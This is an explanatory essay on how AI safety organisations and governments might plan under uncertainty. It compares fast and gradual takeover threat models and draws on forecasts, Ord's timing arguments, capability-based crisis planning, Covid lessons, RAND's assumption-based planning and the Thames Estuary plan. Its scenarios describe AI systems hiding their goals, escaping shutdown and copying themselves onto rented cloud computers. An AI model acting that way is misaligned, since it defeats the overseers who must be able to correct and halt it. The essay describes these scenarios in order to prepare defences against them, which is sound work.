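# Adaptive planning for AI safety: option value, signposts and preset triggers

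## Choosing a safety agenda before knowing how AI might fail

Adaptive planning is a way of making long-term decisions when the future is too uncertain to rely on a single forecast. Planners act now but design the plan to change as evidence comes in. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, researchers, funders and governments have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how an AI catastrophe would unfold, how quickly, or whether one would happen at all. Some of the work takes so long that it couldn't be finished in time if they waited to find out.

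People often disagree about what to do because they have different threat models. A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe: by what steps, how fast, and with what warning. "AI might be dangerous" is too vague, because a threat model has to be specific enough for a reader to work out what would have to be in place, where, and by when. A specific enough account would be that a company uses its AI systems to design their successors, the successors learn to hide their goals, and within three months no one can switch them off.

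### Fast and slow routes to catastrophe

In a fast takeover, AI systems go from useful tools to beyond human control within weeks or months. The usual cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough to do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and each round takes less time than the one before. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, tells a well-known story of this kind. By the middle of 2027, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do most of the research at a fictional company called OpenBrain, and progress there is ten times as fast as before. By the end of the year there is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers did not intend. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as moving from fully automated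 coding to superintelligence within 2027. People would have even less time than that to notice trouble and still do something about it.

Not all of the writers thought this was the most likely future. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered 2027 the single most likely year, though his median had already moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which means about four futures in five would move more slowly. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, defended the method in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people a specific hypothesis to argue with.

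Humans could lose control to AI gradually, without any single decisive event. Firms hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and their competitors are doing the same. Ministries, courts and armies follow. People keep their job titles and their votes, but fewer of them understand the decisions AI systems make in their name, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. Every step is legal and most are profitable. The process might take decades and produce plenty of warning signs, but none would look like an emergency.

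"Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly humans would lose control to AI, which is easy to confuse with when it would happen. A fast takeover might not come until 2045, while a gradual loss of control could already be under way. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon is therefore not by itself a forecast of a fast takeover. Dates still matter to planners because they limit how much work anyone can finish beforehand.

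### Different dangers, different work

The tools useful for overseeing AI agents, for example, depend on the kind of failure. Against a fast takeover, it helps to have software inside the leading AI companies that logs what their internal agents do, flags suspicious actions and cuts off access. Engineers must install it before the critical months begin, and it has to work on whatever models the company has at that point. This software does little against a gradual loss of control, because in that scenario the agents are doing what their owners asked. There, it helps to have a statute specifying which decisions a human must make, and an inspectorate with the staff and powers to check compliance. A legislature might need years to produce either one.

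The choice of research also depends on how much time a team expects to have. A team worried about next year needs a rough test that can catch a particular model concealing its aims, even if nobody fully understands the test. A team with fifteen years would do better to study how training gives a system aims. This foundational research relies on doctoral students, runs into dead ends and might produce nothing useful for a long time, but its results could apply to kinds of AI that do not exist yet.

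Being able to stop also requires different preparations in the two cases. In the fast case, someone at the company must be able to halt a training run at any hour, and everyone involved must know who that person is and have rehearsed the halt. In the slow case there is no single run to halt, so the equivalent is an international agreement that governments can verify, or public institutions that can take a function back from AI systems after years of relying on them.

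The two kinds of work overlap. Logs from inside a company would be good evidence for an inspectorate, and a foundational result might lead to a practical test sooner than expected. Carry-over is the share of work done for one scenario that keeps its value if another turns out to be true. If carry-over were close to complete, choosing the wrong scenario would waste little work, and the planning problem would mostly disappear.

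### A 40-person organisation plans three years

A hypothetical research organisation with 40 staff faces ordinary difficulties. Twenty-two of the staff do technical research on AI models, ten work on law and policy, and eight handle hiring, money and operations. Its funding lasts until the end of 2029. In December 2026 its board has to approve a plan for the next three years, but the staff disagree about which catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

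The board could choose an agenda, a sustained programme of research or policy work built around one view of the problem. For example, it could assign all 22 technical researchers to work on monitoring software for AI companies. Over three years they would become very good at it, but the specialised code, contacts and habits they acquired might be much less useful to any other programme.

The organisation could instead put its funds into general-purpose capacity, meaning people, money, skills, institutions and influence that can serve many agendas. Examples include an engineer who can run large experiments, a cash reserve, and a policy analyst whose calls officials return. Capacity doesn't prevent any catastrophe until the organisation uses it, so its value depends on what the organisation can later do with it.

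Part of that worth is option value, the extra worth of keeping later choices open when the people making them will learn something first. People tend to forget that it depends on this learning. Suppose the board leaves a fifth of the budget unassigned until the middle of 2028. If by then the staff know more about which threat is real, and can still act on it, the reserve was worth holding. If they have learned nothing, or the crisis has already passed, holding it gained nothing. Option value depends on the odds, the quality of the evidence and the cost of switching.

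Whether the staff can still act depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time is how long a response takes to produce results. A signpost is an observable event or measurement showing that a scenario is becoming more likely or that an assumption is failing, and warning time is how long passes between a readable signpost and the moment a response must already work. Say the organisation needs nine months to build a monitoring tool and persuade a company to install it. It can wait for the signpost if the warning time is two years, but with six months of warning the tool will be three months late unless work starts before the signpost appears.

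A flexible plan still involves acting now. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) uses a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026, the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Xavier explicitly rejects waiting for certainty and recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly, monitoring what happens and revising, with some of the revisions agreed in advance. The article is a synthesis and does not test the framework it proposes, so it is poor evidence that adaptive governance works, but it clearly distinguishes adaptive planning from waiting. In the invented organisation, waiting would leave 40 people following the news, whereas a flexible plan would have all of them working in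 January on things the board chose partly because they will be useful in more than one future.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The board would have an easier time if forecasters agreed, and they don't. Near the early end is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which updates its forecasts regularly and makes them on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not.)

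On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the dates forward again. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

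The main cause of the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining internal research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November was under 4%.

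That evidence is serious but narrow, because it covers only one company. Outsiders also cannot check all of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn their main conclusion. One of their simpler extrapolations gives mid-2028 instead of 2027.

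The later dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers to a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

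Differences in wording explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The panel's AGI has to be on sale and affordable, while the AI Futures Project's milestones could in principle be reached secretly inside a company. The panel also wasn't told to assume development at full speed, and it answered six months before METR's report. But wording cannot explain two decades, since on skill alone the AI Futures Project's "better than top experts" is a higher bar than the panel's 90th percentile.

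Recent track records favour those who expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies, and only by a little. The panel's own survey, for example, asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

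Still, eighteen months of benchmark scores aren't enough to tell when AI will do every office job, and forecasters who predicted early dates have overestimated the pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were being met at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covered five kinds of expert forecast and concluded that none seemed especially reliable.

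Late dates are not reassuring, either. In May and June, the same panel judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Neither set of dates shows which threat model is right. An automated researcher in 2027 could begin a fast takeover or twenty years of people slowly handing over control.

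If the November forecast is right, the decisive period falls within the first year of the 40-person organisation's plan, when someone hired in the spring will barely have learned the job. If the panel's median is right, AGI arrives two decades after the plan ends, when monitoring software for the models of 2027 will be long obsolete. Preparing for 2038 as a compromise would leave the organisation too late under the first forecast and badly specialised under the second.

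One view is that the organisation should build general-purpose capacity first and choose its agenda when the threat is clearer. Another is that it should choose an agenda now, write down the assumptions behind it, and agree in advance what evidence would lead it to change the plan. A third view, opposed to both, is that it should commit now to preparing for a fast takeover, because there may be no time to switch plans if one happens.

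## The case for building general-purpose capacity first

People can't see distant dangers clearly, so work tailored to one of them too early will often be misdirected. Money, skilled staff and political influence are less prone to this problem because their owners can decide later where to use them. This is the main reason for building general-purpose capacity first. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made the argument at length in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He expected the effort to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, to last for decades, and asked which kinds of work should come early and which late.

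### Why early specific work can miss

Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years looking for ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most pressing risk, or that her part of the AI problem was not the critical part. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical research. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee any of this, but he thinks she left herself more exposed to bad luck than necessary, since she could have done the work later with a better idea of where to direct it.

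He calls the underlying problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, and what would help. If nothing else mattered, an hour of work would always be worth more the later it was done.

Some kinds of work, though, gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. A correction in the second year improves many more years of work than the same correction in the twentieth. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in a single risk when it should be training people who can work on several.

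Self-improvement is also more useful the earlier it happens. A researcher who learns to run large experiments at 25 can use the skill for longer than one who learns at 50. Ord counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement, but only if the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep. For an organisation, reducing its risk of collapse also counts.

Another way to build capacity is growth, which means using labour now to have more of it later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting people to the cause can work much faster, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord thought a movement might grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached most of the people likely to join, and that one early hour of this work could well produce a hundred hours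 later. He also warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or fall apart.

Nearsightedness affects general-purpose resources least because they can be used for whatever the last important steps turn out to be. Ord therefore favoured course setting, self-improvement, growth and building such resources in the early years, and direct work on particular risks in the later years, with an allowance for research that has to pass through many stages in order. Career advice would change over time, since newcomers might do best at first by recruiting others or helping to set the direction, later by accumulating flexible resources, and eventually by doing specialist technical work.

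### A tenfold loss and a tenfold gain

Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done now would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that labour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction would produce ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with the same hour of later research, an hour spent today on growth or direction is worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent today on specific research. Ord doesn't multiply the two figures himself, and both are order-of-magnitude guesses with no data behind them.

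They also depend on how much time is left. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He concluded from this that most of the risk from AI lay about 25 to 35 years ahead.

Compound growth needs that much time. If a movement grows by 15% a year, one hour of recruiting becomes a hundred hours after about 33 years, which is within Ord's window, but only two hours after five years and one and a half after three. The 40-person organisation, whose plan runs for three years, couldn't expect growth to multiply its efforts tenfold before its money ran out.

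The loss from nearsightedness should shrink as well. In 2014, people who wanted to make advanced AI safe had no way to experiment on anything like today's language models, but people who want to make the models of 2028 safe can test the models of 2026, which will probably resemble them in many ways. By Ord's reasoning, then, the case for general-purpose capacity weakens as the danger approaches.

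### Planning for a date nobody knows

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median estimate is 2038, and he puts an 80% chance on such AI arriving between three and a hundred years from the time of writing.

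Ord's main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others see things less clearly. Individual forecasts are wide too. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who at the time had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

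Because so much is uncertain, Ord thinks the AI safety community is probably underrating work that takes five years or more to produce results. His examples include founding a research field, building an organisation, training students, doing foundational research, and rising to a senior post in government. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord says they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

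Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time and makes the book too late, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. A loss of that size rarely changes which project is best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

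The same calculation works with other forecasts. Suppose a slow project would be *m* times as valuable as a quick one if both finished in time, and *p* is the chance that AI arrives before the slow one is done. Ignoring the smaller chance that the quick project is also late, the slow one is better whenever *m* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1. With Ord's *p* of 20%, the slow project has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable. If *p* is 50%, it has to be more than twice as valuable, and if *p* is 65%, about three times. In November, the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI better than top experts arriving before 2028 at up to 65%. On such a forecast, *p* for a five-year project would be higher still.

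Ord's argument can hold even if transformative AI arrives quite early, provided the slow project is good enough. In an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he accepted that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but said a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for it. Those multipliers are the weak point of the argument. Founders of successful movements can point to them in hindsight, but many people spend five years on an organisation or a book that has almost no effect. The calculation also assigns full value to a project that finishes a month before transformative AI arrives, although many of the projects on Ord's list need years of use to justify the effort.

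Ord still strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early AI. He thinks the people who already work on AI safety are hedging heavily against early arrival, and may even be betting on it, though he admits he can't see everything they are doing. He also concedes that direct work is more valuable today because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. In some cases, this increase in value is larger than the value slow projects lose because they might arrive too late.

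In the interview, Ord compared the problem to a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. But if it stops there and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Ord wants the safety community as a whole to cover every plausible timeframe, with each person specialising in what they are well placed to do. The 40-person organisation could reasonably concentrate on one timeframe, provided its board had checked that other groups were covering the rest.

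*Broad Timelines* defends slow work, but slow work can be specific, such as a five-year research programme on how training gives a system aims. General-purpose capacity can also be quick to build, since a cash reserve can be ready in a month. Ord's later argument gives some support to the case for general capacity. He says that the longer AI takes to arrive, the more the world will have changed by then, perhaps with different leading companies, core technology and balance of power between countries. Plans that depend on the details of 2026 will then be worth less.

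The two essays are in some tension, however. In 2014 Ord argued for delaying specific work because people would see the threat better as it got closer. In 2026 he says the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us. Both can be true if people learn what kind of danger they face some time before they learn when it will arrive. If they learn both at the last moment, they won't have time to use the options that general-purpose capacity keeps open.

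### Which capabilities are useful in many futures

It's harder to check that a resource is general than to claim it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to check this for governments in a pilot they finished in August. Capability-based planning comes from defence and homeland security. Planners take a wide range of scenarios and ask what they would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers they would need to shut it down without knowing how likely the scenario is.

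The pilot covered four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each kind, the team chose three either-or questions in advance, to make any bias visible. For loss of control, they asked whether the AI was in a few hands or many, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had been improving itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for scenarios to fit each one. They wanted variety, so they didn't select scenarios by likelihood. As a warning about bias, Mengesha and colleagues cite the American government's national planning scenarios. Of those 15 scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, and the list of capabilities that planners drew from them was skewed in the same direction.

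A capability in the pilot is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already deployed. The raters took each capability through each scenario and asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared for it?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored how effective the capability would be and how much harm it would do to others, each on a three-point scale.

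The team tried five rules for turning these ratings into priorities, because the right rule depends on what a government wants. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. Stricter rules count only the scenarios in which nothing else could replace the capability, or in which it changes the course of the crisis. Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible bodies into action) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government could start on both before settling how much risk it is willing to take. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators work, and they expect both steps to cost little.

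The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation qualified in just 4% of scenarios, because good coordination helps in almost every crisis but seldom ends one. Containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. The team also judged that governments could not generally improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated, and that improvising would be hardest in crises involving loss of control or concentration of power. Existing institutions could take on more of the response to a biological or cyber attack.

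These results rest on very few judgements. The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves instead of asking outside experts. With fewer than 30 scenarios in the library, 4% amounts to about one scenario. They also preferred scenarios with a clear triggering event, which suits sudden crises much better than a gradual loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and treat the ranking as tentative. The pilot usefully shows that a small team can test claims of generality one scenario at a time, but it provides too little evidence to settle which capabilities a government should pay for.

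### How UK pandemic planning failed to transfer

Mengesha and colleagues use the UK's pandemic planning to show what can go wrong when a government prepares for one scenario. A flu pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19, and this weakened the response.

In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), concludes that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for flu. The officials who wrote it had intended it to be flexible enough for other pandemics, but the government virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 came.

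The planners also gave little thought to preventing deaths. They assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which Hallett calculates would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in the UK's 2020 population. They aimed to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The strategy contained nothing about suppressing a virus, and the country had no system for testing and contact tracing that it could scale up to a pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than preparing for flu. He had an interest in criticising the doctrine he inherited, though he had been responsible for it for a year and a half when the pandemic began.

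A table of past outbreaks in the inquiry's report gives his view some support. Infection without symptoms was also widespread in the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. A serious plan to stop the spread of flu would have had to deal with such infections, and might have helped against Covid-19. The UK's plan worked poorly against Covid-19 partly because it was designed for flu, but also because it aimed to cope with a pandemic rather than stop the spread.

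Other preparations transferred very well. Vaccines normally take 10 to 20 years to develop. The UK had developed one Covid-19 vaccine and authorised two more within a year of its first case. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (2026), attributes this partly to decades of earlier research, including work on mRNA vaccines, many of them first conceived as cancer treatments. She also credits the country's clinical research infrastructure and existing networks of experts. One study estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023.

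The RECOVERY trial, which could test several drugs at once, is another example. According to Oxford BRC, the biomedical research centre where one of the trial's leaders worked, hospitals across the UK were running it within a week of it being designated urgent research, and it produced its first findings three months later. It showed that dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked against Covid-19. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK, according to Hallett.

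These successes are good evidence that capacity built for other purposes can help in an unforeseen emergency. But that capacity was a working system of laboratories, regulators and hospitals that dealt with diseases every day, and some of it began as research specifically on cancer. The 2011 strategy, by contrast, was supposed to be adaptable, but nobody had worked out what adapting it would involve. For the 40-person organisation, this suggests that engineers who regularly run experiments on current models are a better general resource than a team kept free for whatever comes up.

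The comparison with AI is limited. Viruses have more in common with each other than a fast takeover has with a gradual loss of control, so capacity built for one AI scenario may well be less useful in another. Even the vaccines took a year, and a fast takeover would be over by then. General capacity is also expensive to maintain. Hallett warns that the capability the UK had in 2020 will wither without continued investment, but Ord's argument for early self-improvement covers only improvements that need little upkeep.

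### The risk of never getting to the specific work

The most serious objection to building capacity first is that there may never be an obvious moment to stop. Next year the threat will still be unclear, a few more good hires will still look worthwhile, and the reserve will still be reassuring. An organisation that reasons this way every year could become large and well connected but useless in a crisis. A government could make the same mistake with the pilot's results if it chose capabilities by how many scenarios they help in. It would fund coordination first and might never fund containment, which it can't improvise and which matters most in some of the worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify which capabilities a government should have, but not when to invest in them.

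Ord anticipated part of this in 2014. He said it would obviously be wrong to hoard research labour until the last possible year, and he wanted some specific research done early to help show whether a risk was credible, attract academics to the field, and keep supporters who would lose interest in a purely abstract cause. This answer is only partly satisfying because it values early research for what it adds to direction and growth. An organisation already growing quickly could use it as a reason to do very little early research.

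A better reply is that Ord's argument applied to a limited period. He recommended the emphasis on course setting, self-improvement and growth for "the next decade", with more of the specific research to follow in the decades after. That decade ended in 2024. Anyone who uses the essay today to put off specific work is ignoring its timetable, and Ord now thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The view still implies that some people should be doing specific work already while others build capacity, and that the share of specific work should rise as the danger gets closer.

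The 40-person organisation could follow that advice by putting, say, eight of its 22 technical researchers on monitoring software in January. They might produce something a company needs in 2027, and they would find out what companies are willing to install, which would help the board choose its next agenda. The other 14 could work on a range of problems and build skills that the organisation can use later, assuming that researchers can change direction quickly enough. But Ord doesn't say how fast the balance should shift, and "when the threat is clearer" is too vague for a board to act on. Its members could agree to the principle in December 2026 and still be arguing in 2028 about whether the threat was clear enough.

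## The case for plans with signposts and preset responses

The board could settle that argument before the plan starts by agreeing what the organisation will do if the plan's assumptions fail. Military planners in the United States developed a method for this as the Cold War ended. Flood engineers on the River Thames use a similar method that also sets dates for decisions.

### Starting from what a plan takes for granted

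Long-range planners often extend current trends into a single likely future and prepare for that. The US Army ran into the weakness of this approach around 1990, when it was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead while the Soviet empire collapsed. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Army, developed an alternative called assumption-based planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explained how to take an existing plan and look for ways that future events could make it fail.

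The work has five steps: list the plan's assumptions, find the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, define signposts, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions. An assumption is any assertion about the future that underlies the plan, however certain the planners feel about it. It is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. The Army, for example, assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces and spent a lot of effort preparing to. That assumption wasn't load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone on some occasion. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, since the whole concept would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

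An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. Planners therefore have to consider what could happen, not just what they expect. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An invasion, a request from the host countries to leave, or public opinion at home could have broken that assumption. So could the disappearance of the Soviet threat, which happened even though few planners would have put it at the top of the list.

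Planners then work out what to watch and what to do. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of someone driving an unreliable car to a dinner date on Friday. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour today about borrowing their car on Friday is a hedging action, because it prepares the driver for a breakdown. Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily, since hedging requires them to imagine in some detail that the plan has already failed.

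### What RAND found in the Army's plan

RAND tried the method on an Army document from September 1990 that described how the Army expected to fight in future. The researchers read the supporting papers, interviewed the officers who had developed the concept, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues printed nine of the assumptions as a sample, and thought only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. This is a good reason to do the exercise, because in that sample the assumptions the officers had written down seemed to matter less.

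To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the researchers asked a group of experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. The experts had to guess the Army's missions in the world they woke up to, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. They asked, for example, whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions by military means, and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. The researchers used the questions as a list of changes that informed people thought could matter. The experts wrote their questions alone, revised them after seeing everyone else's, then ranked them and explained their relevance. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on assignment there.

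Dewar and colleagues matched the questions to the assumptions by discussion, and they concede that they had no systematic procedure for this step. In this way they found four assumptions that might fail. At a three-day workshop, military experts then worked through four imagined worlds, each with one of these assumptions false.

The world in which American long-range weapons no longer worked was fairly easy to plan for, because other countries would first have to demonstrate technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, and then put it into service. Both events would be visible, and the usual delay between them would give the Army a rough schedule. The shaping action was to concentrate research money on staying ahead. But the participants also had to consider a surprise in battle, like the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Dewar and colleagues argued that some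 hedging should begin immediately because such a surprise would come without warning.

In another world, the United Nations had taken over the Army's role in keeping global stability. The participants could not find any single event that would clearly signal that this world was arriving. One UN intervention would prove little, and even several in a row would be ambiguous. They still planned for it, with a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a regular force that trained the reserves. They preferred this world to the present one, so their shaping actions were meant to bring it about. A gradual loss of control to AI would also be hard to spot, because no single event would clearly signal it.

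Planners can't take every shaping and hedging action at once, so they need to know which can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption behind an action might fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to work. An action can wait for its signpost only if the signpost would appear early enough for the action to work before the assumption fails. If there would be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still help when started after the failure.

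There is little evidence that this approach improves plans. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, because that would require a competing plan to compare it with. They rely instead on planners finding the method useful. Dewar describes a manufacturing company in late 2000 whose plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning was taken aback to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished that work. The company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, but still not fully prepared.

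The oil company Shell is a more impressive example. By Peter Schwartz's account, which Dewar and colleagues retell, Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. Its planners asked what would happen if the Soviet Union opened up and Europe dropped its informal 35% limit on Soviet gas. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev among the leaders whose rise might signal such a change. Shell tried harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. Success stories like this can't show how often the method works, because they are easy to remember and the failures go unpublished.

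### How the Thames plan sets dates for decisions

In a plan built on adaptive pathways, planners map several possible routes and mark the points where they can switch between them. A leading example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published with its partners in 2012. Tidal defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). They include walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a line of gates in east London that close against storm tides.

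The plan ties each major upgrade to a physical threshold. The agency wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. As the sea rises, staying within that limit will require higher walls upstream. The downstream threshold is based on the water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold as 5.24 metres above the national reference level.

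A threshold isn't enough to tell the agency when to decide, because a barrier takes decades to plan and build. The decision falls due one lead time before the threshold:

latest decision date = date the threshold is reached − lead time

If a new barrier has to be working by 2070 and will take 30 years to approve and build, the agency must choose it by 2040. It can keep collecting evidence until then, but waiting longer would leave a period without adequate protection. The date when the threshold will be reached is a forecast, so a cautious planner uses an early estimate instead of a central one. For its ten-year review, the agency used the highest rate of sea-level rise in the UK's official projections.

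The agency checks conditions in the estuary every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences, and the number of people living behind them. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency keeps the planned height of each upgrade and brings its date forward. The 2021 monitoring review found that sea level at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990.

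The resulting changes were large, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows. The deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the future barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The agency originally favoured two options, improving the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but new estimates brought the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together. It therefore kept every option open and promised to reassess them by 2030.

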